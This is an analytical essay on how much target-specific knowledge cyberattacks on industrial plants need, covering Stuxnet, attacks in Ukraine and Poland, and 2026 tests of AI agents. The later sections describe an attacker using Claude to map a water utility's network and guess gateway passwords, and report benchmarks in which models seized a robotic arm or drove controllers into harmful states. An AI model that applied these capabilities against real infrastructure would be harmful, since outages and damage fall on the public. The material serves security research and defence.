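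Langner (2010) credits the attackers with an extreme amount of intelligence about the plant's layout, a full understanding of how the IR-1 centrifuge operates, and insider knowledge of the Siemens products. In his later study he adds that they could not have learned the plant's design and operation simply by analysing network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz. He offers no proof, and Stuxnet's use of the project files shows how much detail the computers held, but his claim is plausible for the kind of knowledge he means. A configuration file may show that a valve exists and what signal opens it, but it is less likely to show that Iran added the valve because its centrifuges kept failing, or how a rotor behaves when the valve stays shut. Langner suggests that the attackers drew on people who had already spent years supplying Iran with doctored equipment.

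Stuxnet's code gives only partial evidence of how its authors learned about the plant. Falliere and colleagues traced about 12,000 infections by the later versions to ten initial infections, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet sent its operators the names and network addresses of the computers it infected, and whether they had the Siemens software. Langner concludes that the attackers were going through contractors, whose laptops and USB sticks would eventually reach the plant, and that the reports could have revealed the contractors' other clients and perhaps undeclared nuclear sites. The later versions therefore did some reconnaissance, but they can't have been the source of the plant details already in the 2007 version.

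Earlier spyware is a better candidate. Falliere and colleagues suppose that an insider stole the design documents, or that an early version of Stuxnet or some other program collected them, but they call this speculation. McDonald and colleagues later found that the 2007 version shares part of its code base with Flame, a large espionage program. That connects the developers of the two programs, but it doesn't show that Flame copied drawings from Natanz. Rosenzweig suspected that Flame had done the spying for Stuxnet, but he was also guessing. The newspaper account he summarises does describe software, called a beacon, that mapped the installation, and then a long effort to get the data out of Iran unnoticed.

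The story of an insider comes entirely from reporting. In *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) wrote that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. They reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch then got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company, supplied data crucial to Stuxnet's development, and later delivered the program. SecAlerts' *Secret Dutch Mole Aided CIA and Mossad Stuxnet Cyber Attack on Iran*, a summary of the same story, adds that he went in several times to collect configuration details so that the developers could update the code. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* attributes the account to four intelligence sources.

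In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* revised part of this account. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that, after a two-year investigation, the paper named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, as the person who released the program in the plant. Its reporters had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services. In the new version, Stuxnet arrived with water pumps, according to SystemTek (2024). Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm this because the matter was still classified, and Langner replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. The revision concerns who delivered the program and adds no support for the claim that someone had earlier walked through the plant collecting its settings. The detail in the code makes such a visit plausible, but stolen documents could account for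 much of that detail.

### How much damage it did

Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so most estimates start from the centrifuge counts in the IAEA's quarterly reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond worked out that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In one module, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. IR-1 centrifuges broke often anyway, at up to ten per cent a year according to officials close to the IAEA, but these losses were well above the usual rate. Albright and his colleagues also considered poor manufacture. They didn't rule it out, but they found it odd that one module did so much worse than the one before it and that its machines took so long to fail. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation.

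The effect of the pressure attack is even less clear. The Institute for Science and International Security calculates that it might have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, about 18 per cent. These are the 54 centrifuges that stayed open, minus the 24 in the feed stage, which the attack probably spared. Up to 20 per cent of the plant's machines crashed in its early days, which is close to this estimate, but the institute points out that incompetent operation could have had the same result.

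Other estimates are higher. The Jerusalem Post reports about 2,000 ruined centrifuges. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*, which follows *de Volkskrant*, estimates a thousand ruined centrifuges and a delay of several years. Langner puts the setback at two years, but also says that any problems shown in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

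Production figures cast doubt on the larger claims about Stuxnet's effect. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the number of centrifuges was falling, although it stayed far below what the design should have achieved. By the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Despite the intelligence and testing behind it, the attack seems to have had a modest and temporary effect, though Langner thinks the attackers wanted a modest effect.

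### The price of staying hidden

Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding it. The attackers wanted broken centrifuges to look like the result of bad engineering, so the pressure attack replayed old readings and monitored the centrifuges closely so that it could stop in time. He says they could have destroyed everything by letting the pressure rise until the gas solidified, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. But Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

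Stuxnet's authors needed some of their knowledge of Natanz to do any damage of this kind. Even a crude pressure attack would have failed if the relief valves had opened. But knowing how the plant normally ran, such as how many valves open in two days, probably mattered mostly for avoiding notice. An attacker who did not mind discovery could have managed with less knowledge, which complicates the use of Stuxnet as proof that serious attacks need target knowledge.

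The later version suggests the same. It didn't require knowledge of stage sizes, relief valves or labels, and Langner considers it much simpler and much less stealthy. The Institute for Science and International Security nevertheless believes that it did more damage than the earlier pressure attack, destroying most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit, and that the attackers switched because the pressure attack wasn't breaking enough machines. If so, they did better with less knowledge of the plant. The comparison is imperfect because the later version also spread far more aggressively, and nobody knows how often either attack ran. The later version's speed attack also still required knowledge of the converters and controllers that the inspectors could not identify.

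Stuxnet shows that at least one real weapon depended on facts nobody could have deduced, and that its makers went to great lengths to get them. Rosenzweig, who takes the newspaper account as broadly accurate, estimates that the effort took a very sophisticated state up to four years. He infers that attacks with physical effects will almost certainly come from powers like China or Russia. Langner draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he considers the tactics generic and attributes the expense to this particular target and the attackers' wish for secrecy. One case can't settle the disagreement, since Natanz was a secret plant of a very rare type, and the effort of learning how it worked is a poor guide to the effort of learning how an ordinary electrical substation works.

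## How much target knowledge other attacks needed

### The case that strong states have the advantage

Some political scientists concluded from Stuxnet that only strong states can mount serious attacks, because good intelligence about a target is so expensive to gather. They were answering a popular view, which Jon Lindsay called the Cyber Revolution thesis in 2013, that the internet favours the weak because attack keeps getting easier, defence keeps getting harder, and anonymity shields attackers from retaliation. Lindsay thought Stuxnet supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that cyber weapons add a little to the power of states that are already strong, because software that breaks machinery is so complicated to develop.

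Lindsay gave more of his reasons in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello over how revolutionary cyberattacks were. The US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the staff, equipment and experience its intelligence agencies already had. Iran spent little on defence, relying on default passwords and leaving publicly known flaws unpatched. Lindsay asked why there hadn't been more major attacks if attacking was so much easier than defending. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure.

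Long, in *A cyber SIOP?* (2017), explains why cyberattacks take so much target-specific work. The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war, and Long asks what a similar plan for cyberattacks would require. A nuclear planner needs to know where a target is, how much blast it can withstand and what defends it, and can then use the same warhead against many different targets. A cyber planner has to find each target's weaknesses, write a payload that exploits them and establish a way in. Long calls these intelligence requirements "immense". The work is also hard to reuse, since a way into the communications of an air-defence missile may be useless against a ballistic missile. Planners can rarely improvise. In 2011, US officials considered cyberattacks on air defences for the Libya campaign and for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but rejected them partly because they would take too long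 to prepare.

Knowledge of the target also lets an attacker limit the harm. A government that wants to cut the power to a barracks but not to the hospital next door has to know which lines feed each building. Some of what strong states spend on intelligence therefore goes toward limiting harm, and a less scrupulous attacker can skip that work.

Rid and McBurney similarly argue in *Cyber-Weapons* (2012) that ready-made tools cause embarrassment and inconvenience, while truly destructive attacks require "bespoke and highly complex packages". In a passage Schneier quotes in *On Cyberwar Hype*, they compare the ready-made tools to paintball guns and the most powerful ones to guided missiles programmed with intelligence about the target.

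There is good reason to think target knowledge is hard to acquire, but the historical record supports this less than it seems to. Strong states may have carried out the early attacks for other reasons. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that cyberwar works best for countries that can deter reprisals, so weaker ones may hold back from fear rather than ignorance. Lindsay himself points out that people could do a lot of harm with box cutters but mostly don't, because they would gain nothing. Either fear of reprisals or lack of gain would keep the number of attackers small even if target knowledge were easy to acquire.

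Long also makes an exception for commercial systems that are constantly connected to the outside world, which include much of what a modern country depends on. He expects these to be fairly easy targets, even for an attacker who does only modest reconnaissance, for instance on social media. He thinks attackers could stockpile payloads for widely used commercial software and get into such systems in days rather than months. His example is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payment instructions. The example is imperfect, because the thieves seem to have spent about a year in the bank's network before they stole $81 million.

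### Attacks from 2012 to 2026

Enough attacks are now well documented to compare them. Security companies, including Symantec, ESET, Cisco, Mandiant and the industrial specialist Dragos, investigated many of the older ones. The main account of the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team. In August 2026 the team disclosed another attack in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). A joint US advisory (AA26-231A), NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), covers the most recent campaign.

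| Attack | Effect | Target facts needed | Time inside beforehand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamoon, 2012 | Erased about 30,000 office computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco; oil production continued | A way into the office network | Unclear | Symantec |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Erased disks; attackers published stolen files | Where the valuable files and main servers were | Months | FBI |
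| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Remote-access passwords; how to work the operators' screens | Six months or more | US government and SANS Institute |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Addresses and settings of devices at one substation | Probably months | ESET and Dragos |
| Triton, 2017 | Unplanned safety shutdown of a Saudi petrochemical plant | Exact model and version of the safety controllers; the route to them | Almost a year before reaching the safety system | Mandiant |
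| NotPetya, 2017 | Erased computers worldwide; about $10 billion in losses | Which accounting program Ukrainian companies used | About ten weeks at the program's publisher; very little at most victims | ESET and Cisco |
| Pipedream, 2022 | None known; investigators found the tools before anyone used them | None built in | None known | Dragos and US agencies |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Over 600 apartment buildings in Lviv lost heating for about two days | Addresses of the heating controllers | Perhaps nine months | Dragos |
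| Poland, wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 30 sites lost remote control; generation continued | Working logins; which devices still had default passwords | At least three weeks at some sites | CERT Polska |
| Poland, large heat and power plant, 2025 | Security software blocked the attempt to erase workstations | Network layout; administrators' accounts | Up to nine months | CERT Polska |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, 2025 | Steam turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Where the controllers were on the network | About a week of reconnaissance | CERT Polska |
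| Siemens controllers, 2026 | No disruption reported | Which controllers are exposed; attackers are still collecting more | Continuing | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA |

How long intruders spend inside a network is only a rough measure of how much they needed to know, because they also wait for orders, for a convenient date or for a way past some obstacle. At the large Polish plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, intruders were active from March 2025, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the group active in the spring was the one that attacked in December. The intruders took screenshots of individual machines and looked through computers with "scada" in their names. On 29 December, the attackers launched a program that erases files on almost any Windows computer. It used nothing the intruders might have learned about turbines. Security software halted it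 on more than 100 machines.

### Ukraine's blackouts and Triton

In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened the circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They had first broken in at least six months earlier through infected email attachments, and gradually collected passwords for the control network.

The attackers needed target-specific knowledge, but the companies' control screens already laid out much of it for human operators. An operator's screen has to show which breaker belongs to which substation, and anyone who can see the screen and move the mouse can use it too. Cutting the power this way required some familiarity with control rooms but hardly any understanding of grid physics. The attackers also corrupted the devices that connected the substations to the control room, so engineers had to drive out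 and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, though the companies worked without full remote control for much longer.

The 2016 attack was more automated. A program called Industroyer sent commands in the standard languages that grid equipment uses in many countries. Knowing those languages is product knowledge, which the attackers combined with details of a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour.

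Dragos later argued that the attackers had intended to do much more. The program also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Without the relays, engineers who hurried to restore the power might have damaged their own equipment. But the program had the relays' network addresses backwards, so its messages never arrived. If Dragos is right about the intention, only the cruder part of the attack worked. The rest failed because of a programming error rather than ignorance of the substation, so the case is stronger evidence that attackers need testing than that they need intelligence. However, testing such an attack requires a fairly faithful copy of the target, and building that copy requires intelligence.

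The Triton malware targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, separate computers that shut the process down before it becomes dangerous. The attackers spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they reached the workstation that programs these controllers. Triton worked only on one controller model running certain versions of its internal code. When the attackers tried to install it in 2017, some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the intrusion.

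Nobody has published the Triton attackers' plan, and no program for manipulating the chemical process itself has come to light. An attacker who only wanted to stop the plant could have done it with far less effort. Someone who wanted an explosion or a toxic release would have needed to disable the safety system unnoticed and then drive the process into a dangerous state, which takes a lot of knowledge of the process. The attackers were patient and well resourced, but they didn't get past the first step.

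### Poland, December 2025

The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms needed little target-specific knowledge. It hit the usually unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. According to CERT Polska, every farm had the same make of firewall, and staff could log in to it from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have worked at many of them.

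Once inside, the attackers relied heavily on default passwords, which let them load corrupted software onto one make of controller, delete the files on another, and reset the devices that carried signals to the grid operator. The corrupted software was a modified copy of a version that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere. They could have prepared the corrupted copy without knowing anything about a particular farm.

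The pattern of damage also suggests that the attackers had little local knowledge. They seem to have automated part of the work, going through devices in order of network address. If the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the next addresses in that part of the network. The attackers ran their erasing program on some operators' computers where the default password still worked. Where someone had set a different password, they tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Attackers who simply tried the default password everywhere would have produced much the same results.

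The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operator could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska says the attackers' level of access also created a risk that generation would stop.

On the same day, the attackers also attacked a manufacturing company unconnected to the energy sites. CERT Polska considers it a target of opportunity. Someone had earlier stolen the company's firewall configuration and posted it on a criminal forum. So the attackers did have target-specific knowledge in this case, which may well be why they chose the company.

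The smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents, is the most informative case because a physical process stopped there. The attackers entered through a private APN, a closed section of the mobile network that companies use to link remote equipment. This APN let any device on it contact any other, a mistake that is apparently common in Poland and elsewhere. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' activity back to a wind farm.

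Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* reports that the intruders scanned this network and found a controller at the plant that still had its default administrator password. From there they scanned the plant's own network and found three Siemens controllers. Security Affairs' *Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* reports that the reconnaissance took roughly a week. The intruders then switched the Siemens controllers to stop mode and set a password that kept the staff from restarting them.

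The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. To shut them down, the attackers had to find the controllers, but they didn't need to know what each valve did or how a turbine behaves under load. "Stop" is a standard function of the product, and the plant's own engineering determined what happened next. The staff reacted quickly, and the residents kept their heating.

### What raises and lowers the need

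Across these cases, attackers needed more target knowledge when they wanted to hit one target precisely, stay hidden while the damage built up, or break equipment in a controlled way. Stuxnet's developers had all three goals, while the attackers in Poland had none of them. Triton's developers apparently wanted at least to change a safety system without anyone noticing.

An attack on a German steel mill fits the pattern too. Long cites a 2014 report that attackers interfered with the mill's control systems until staff could not shut it down safely, which caused massive damage. Germany's information-security agency, which disclosed the case, said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes. The agency never named the mill, and outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers intended the damage.

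Indiscriminate attacks needed far less knowledge of their targets. The attackers behind NotPetya put their program into an update of accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used, and it then spread by itself. It disabled systems at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, about whose networks the attackers probably knew almost nothing. The lack of targeting largely explains the scale of the damage, which would have been much less if the program had checked where it was, as Stuxnet did.

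Extortionists need little process knowledge because their victims already know which systems matter most. In 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They did not attack the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, kept it closed for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

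Attackers need even less knowledge of the target when its devices are standard and poorly protected. The FrostyGoop attackers sent commands to heating controllers over a common industrial protocol that has no way to verify the sender. The controllers then reported false measurements, and hundreds of buildings lost heat in January. Sending the commands was simple, although the attackers may have been in the network since the previous April.

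A precise, hidden and physically destructive attack by people who knew little about the target would be a clear counterexample to the pattern, but none has come to light. In several attacks, including the one at the large Polish plant, the attackers learned more than they strictly needed. These attacks don't contradict the pattern, because knowledge can be useful without being necessary.

The record is skewed, though, so a dozen famous cases are a poor basis for estimating success rates. A well-hidden attack may pass for an accident and never reach a list like this one, so careful attacks look rarer than they are. Crude attacks also look more successful than they are, because companies rarely publish the ones that fail.

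The US advisory of August 2026 describes attackers who use internet scanning services to find poorly protected Siemens controllers, and AI to write attack scripts from public information. The agencies believe that this dramatically reduces the expertise and time required. They also believe that the attackers are reading data from the controllers to understand the sites and prepare for later disruption. If so, the attackers themselves think that product knowledge is enough to get in, but that they need to know more about the sites to cause the disruption they intend.

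Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the advisory blames no particular group. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. Greig also quotes Brian Proctor, the head of a company that tests industrial security, who calls the reconnaissance the first half of an operation and says the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". The smaller Polish plant supports this for attacks that stop a process, but it seems much too optimistic about the attacker's prospects for anything like Triton.

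### Langner's objection from standardised plants

Langner acknowledges that building Stuxnet took the resources of a state, especially for intelligence, infiltration and testing. But he attributes much of the expense to the unusual target and the attackers' insistence on secrecy, and doesn't think that expense protects other targets. Anyone can now study Stuxnet's generic tactics. Because these tactics relied on legitimate product features, a manufacturer can't block them as quickly as it can fix a bug.

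Others in the field held similar views. The consultant Dale Peterson had long called industrial controllers "insecure by design", which is usually taken to mean that many of them obey any properly formed command, whoever sends it. In a review of one of his articles, the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013) said strategists needed to understand "just how easy it is" to build a weapon against such systems.

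Langner's main point is that power stations, substations and chemical plants are more standardised than enrichment plants, which Khan did not sell ready-made to hundreds of customers. A handful of suppliers serve each industry, and their customers use similar or even identical configurations. An engineer who thoroughly understands the control system of one power station can therefore use most of that knowledge at another with the same product. Langner notes that employers assume this when they advertise for engineers with experience of a named system. Since these engineers earn fairly little and work unpleasant shifts, he thinks attackers would do better to recruit them than to teach hackers about power stations.

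As with default passwords, an attack that would probably fail at one chosen site can still succeed at some sites if the attacker tries many. Suppose a payload written without local knowledge has a 20% chance of working at a given site. Against 100 sites, it would succeed at 20 on average, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of fewer than ten successes is only about 0.2%.

However, the outcomes may not be independent. If all 100 sites came from the same template, the payload might work at every one or at none. The average would still be 20, but there would be an 80% chance of total failure. Standardisation also means that an attacker who can buy or build one copy of the template can find out in advance whether the payload will work. Langner thought testing was the part of Stuxnet furthest out of reach for criminals and terrorists, but for a common product it could be fairly cheap.

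He adds that specialists can package their methods as software tools that take much less skill to use. Attackers who don't mind being discovered can also strike again, because owners may take well over a year to protect similar plants.

Events since 2013 have supported much of this. Pipedream was the sort of toolset he had in mind, made for several brands of controller and not designed for any particular plant. But the investigators thought a state had probably made it, and they found it before it did any harm. The attack on the Polish farms traded precision for scale, much as he had described.

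The attack in Poland also exposed a weak point in Langner's argument. He held that attacking one power station or substation is pretty much pointless, but that simultaneous attacks on many could bring down a grid. The attackers in Poland reached at least 30 sites at once, yet CERT Polska reports that losing all the generation at those sites would not have destabilised the national system at the time. Whether a grid fails depends on which sites go down, how much they are producing and what reserves are available that day. Attackers without this knowledge could try hitting more sites, but 30 were not enough in Poland. To choose 30 sites whose loss would bring down the grid, they would need target-specific knowledge about the grid rather than about each plant.

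### What counts as serious

One reply to Langner is that disruption differs from lasting physical damage. In his exchange with Kello, Lindsay defends the distinction between reversible damage to code and irreversible damage to equipment as useful for deciding what a military may attack. Recovery times in past attacks give the distinction some support. Ukrainian customers got power back within hours, Lviv got its heating back within about two days, and the smaller Polish plant recovered after a short outage. Replacing a wrecked turbine or large transformer can take many months.

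But the line is not sharp. Some of the controllers at the Polish farms could no longer start after the attack, and workers had to repair or replace them at site after site, even though nothing had burned or burst. Reversible harm can also be severe. Maersk had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers, which did not undo the losses of other companies whose goods sat in the wrong port. A few days without heating in a hard winter can kill people, even if the boilers still work afterwards.

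How well the first premise holds therefore depends on what "serious" means. If it means controlled physical damage, roughly as it does for Assante and Lee, the premise is well supported, but it is also nearly true by definition, because attackers need target knowledge to control the damage. If it means costly, NotPetya is a counterexample, and was probably the most expensive cyberattack on record at the time. If it means that many people lose something they depend on, the Colonial Pipeline attack is a counterexample too.

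Even the crudest of these attacks used some facts about the target. The attackers in Poland had to know a network address and whether a default password still worked. But no one can attack a computer without some way of reaching it, so the premise becomes trivial if facts like these are enough to satisfy it. The argument holds only if the missing facts are a real obstacle. They were for an attacker trying to wreck centrifuges over several years without anyone noticing, but at the smaller Polish plant, the attackers found what they needed by scanning the network for about a week.

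## Whether an attacker can learn the target on the spot

An attacker can learn many non-derivable facts by observing the target, as the intruders at the smaller Polish plant did when they scanned its network. How well such facts protect a plant depends on how much an attacker has to observe before acting and whether the attacker can interpret what they find. Until recently, interpreting it took a human specialist with plenty of time, but AI agents may now be able to do much of that work.

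### What a controller reveals about its plant

The debate over how much an intruder can learn from a plant's own equipment predates tests with AI agents. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi argued in 2017 that no single source gives an attacker enough understanding of the process for a targeted attack. For example, the program in a controller may show that output 12 switches on when input 5 passes a limit, but not that output 12 runs a chlorine pump. An engineering drawing shows the pump but not the limit currently set, and the operators' screens show the pump's name but not the rule that controls it. The attacker also has to learn how the devices are connected, which may require more sources.

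*PCaaD* (Green, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) disputed the broad agreement among academics and practitioners that nobody could quietly learn a process from its controllers alone, although two of the researchers had also written the 2017 paper. Engineers build much of a controller's program from the manufacturer's library of standard blocks, and each block stores its data in the same layout wherever it runs. The researchers found that someone who has studied the library can recognise these blocks in an unfamiliar controller and tell what their values mean. They demonstrated this on a widely used Siemens controller, without prior knowledge of its program and with network traffic that looked routine.

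Product knowledge therefore makes a specific target easier to learn by observation. An attacker who knows the library may only need to see which blocks are in the controller's memory, instead of having to work out what each number there does.

An attacker can learn only so much from the blocks. If a plant's engineers wrote their own, the attacker has nothing to compare them with unless they have stolen the source code or seen the same block on another controller. Even when an attacker recognises a block, they may not know what the plant uses it for. One example in *PCaaD* is a block that counts the litres of water a plant has treated. An attacker who recognises it knows how to reset the count, but not whether, for example, the count controls the dosing of a chemical or only goes into a monthly report.

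Attackers already collect this sort of information. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a campaign against controllers in American government facilities, water systems and energy sites. The intruders used the manufacturer's configuration software to connect to exposed devices, and the FBI found that they had taken project files from the controllers. Stuxnet's developers relied on the same kind of file to find the valves at Natanz.

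### Seven pieces of evidence on AI

Nearly all the evidence on AI agents comes from 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the only real attack among these cases, an intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The others are tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks called cyber ranges, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for two. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected agents to real controllers that ran simulated processes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports on a laboratory test by the American consultancy Booz Allen, and Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports on one by the security company Frenos. Forescout, another security company, had a model adapt an attack from one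 controller to a similar one. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a 2025 exercise at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

Dragos, Booz Allen, Frenos and Forescout all sell security products or services, so they stand to gain if infrastructure owners are worried. But Dragos and Forescout report the models' failures prominently, which is some reason to trust the two companies. Anthropic sells the model that the national laboratory used. AISI has no such product to sell, and *PLCBench* comes from university researchers who have none either.

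| Case | What the model had at the start | What it had to find or work out | What stood in its way | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | A foothold in the office network; an order to gather intelligence | That the network led to industrial equipment; a way in | A real organisation's passwords | Found the link; every login attempt failed | Dragos |
| "Cooling Tower" range | Access to a simulated network | A route through a seven-step industrial attack | No defenders | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
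| Four controllers, four simulated processes | A controller's address; a description of the process; a goal; live readings | The protocol; which values mattered; how to reach the goal | Automatic protections, but no staff | Reached the goal in 75 of 240 runs | Zhou and colleagues |
| Booz Allen's laboratory factory | The boundaries of the network's sections | The devices, their weaknesses and a route to them | Firewalls and security software; a human had to approve physical steps | Met all eight goals | Pogorelec |
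| Frenos's planning test | Information about the target; a goal | The steps of an attack | Nothing, since the task was planning | About 90% success for the best three of ten models | Sabin |
| Adapting an attack to another controller | A working attack on a similar model; the new controller and its software | How to make the attack work | The device itself | Succeeded with much human help, then destroyed the device | Forescout |
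| National laboratory's simulated water plant | Ready-made attack tools; an attack to reproduce | How to combine the tools | Ordinary Windows protections | Three hours instead of weeks | Anthropic |

### Finding the way to the machinery

An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using commercial AI models for most of the technical work. The attacker had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusions and write the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material, and Dragos analysed more than 350 files to examine the part involving the water utility.

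The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to map it. The attacker was then looking for data to steal, and Dragos saw no sign that they knew much about industrial systems. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant's control systems and the office. Although nobody had mentioned industrial equipment, Claude identified the server as a gateway to it and rated the server a valuable target. According to Dragos, this took hours and would have taken a human team considerably longer.

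The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of candidate passwords, some of them defaults and some based on what it had learned about the utility. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

Claude needed product knowledge to understand what the server was and reconnaissance to find it, and it had both within hours. It lacked a single target-specific fact that it could neither deduce nor observe. Some such facts are much easier to observe than others. The people and machines that run a plant need access to its layout, labels and readings, so an intruder in the right place can see them too. But a password doesn't appear on any screen, and if the staff chose it well, exploring the network for longer won't reveal it.

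Help Net Security calls the attempted attack worthless but Claude's choice of target valuable, because that choice gave an inexperienced attacker the understanding whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. This seems right about choosing the target, but it overstates Claude's contribution. Claude never had to show that it knew which pumps to stop, and someone who knows nothing about water treatment could recognise an industrial gateway from its product name and documentation.

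AISI's "Cooling Tower" range covers more of the attack route, simulating an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest of them averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run reached three. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all seven steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

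AISI also found that users can get better results without knowing more by spending more on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit on an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI notes that its ranges are small and undefended and that the attacker starts with access, and it draws no conclusion about defended systems in the real world.

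Booz Allen gave its models less to start with. It told them only where the sections of the network began and ended, and gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The network, in a laboratory in Virginia, stood in for a factory. It had hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones that a working plant uses. The models met all eight goals, and in the last test a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it. One run went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

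Pogorelec gives two examples of how the models learned as they went. In one test, a model changed the wrong copy of the operators' display, saw that the screens hadn't changed, and found the copy that was in use. The same model also found that a single SCADA gateway had live, logged-in connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Many plants with a SCADA system are likely to have a similar hub, from which an intruder could learn much of the control network's layout.

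In another test, a model found that a protective relay kept sending requests to a device that never responded. The model identified the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an attacker might take the missing device's place. No outsider could have deduced that the device was missing. Like the forgotten contractor's connection, its absence was an exception to common practice, and the model discovered it by watching the network.

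Despite these discoveries, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, much as the attackers in Poland did. How well the result applies to a real factory therefore depends on how many of its passwords are still the defaults. Two months earlier, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) had made the broader claim that a leading model could carry out a complete intrusion against a real network by itself.

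### Learning a process by experiment

*PLCBench* comes closest to testing whether a model can make up for missing knowledge of a plant by trial and error. It gave each agent the controller's network address, the process the controller ran, the harmful state to bring about, and a limited set of live readings. It did not give the agent the controller's protocol, its program, or which stored values governed which pump or heater. One task was to keep a temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds, although a protective function forced cooling above 135°C. Another was to overfill one of four connected tanks while holding a second about half full.

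Zhou and colleagues ran five models on every combination of four commercial controllers and four processes, three times each. The agents had an hour and up to 100 actions. They reached and held the harmful state in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31%. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did so in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once for every combination of controller and process. The other four models succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19%.

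Most failures happened at one of two points. In 98 runs, the agents never got a valid reading from the controller. Of these, 96 involved the two controllers, out of four, whose protocols the agents struggled to use. In another 62 runs, the agents changed a value that mattered to the process but couldn't cause the harmful state or hold it long enough. Few runs failed between these points, as the agents changed a relevant value in 137 of the 142 runs in which they could read the controller.

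The purely target-specific facts were therefore the smallest obstacle. Nobody could deduce which value controlled which pump, but an agent that could read from and write to the controller found a relevant value nearly every time. Communicating with the controller required product knowledge, and keeping the process in a dangerous state required skill in control engineering.

This result needs some qualification because a run counted as a success as soon as the agent changed a relevant value, even if it didn't understand what the value was. The controllers also ran small programs written for the benchmark, and the researchers deliberately left the values open to change. Real plants can have many more values to search through.

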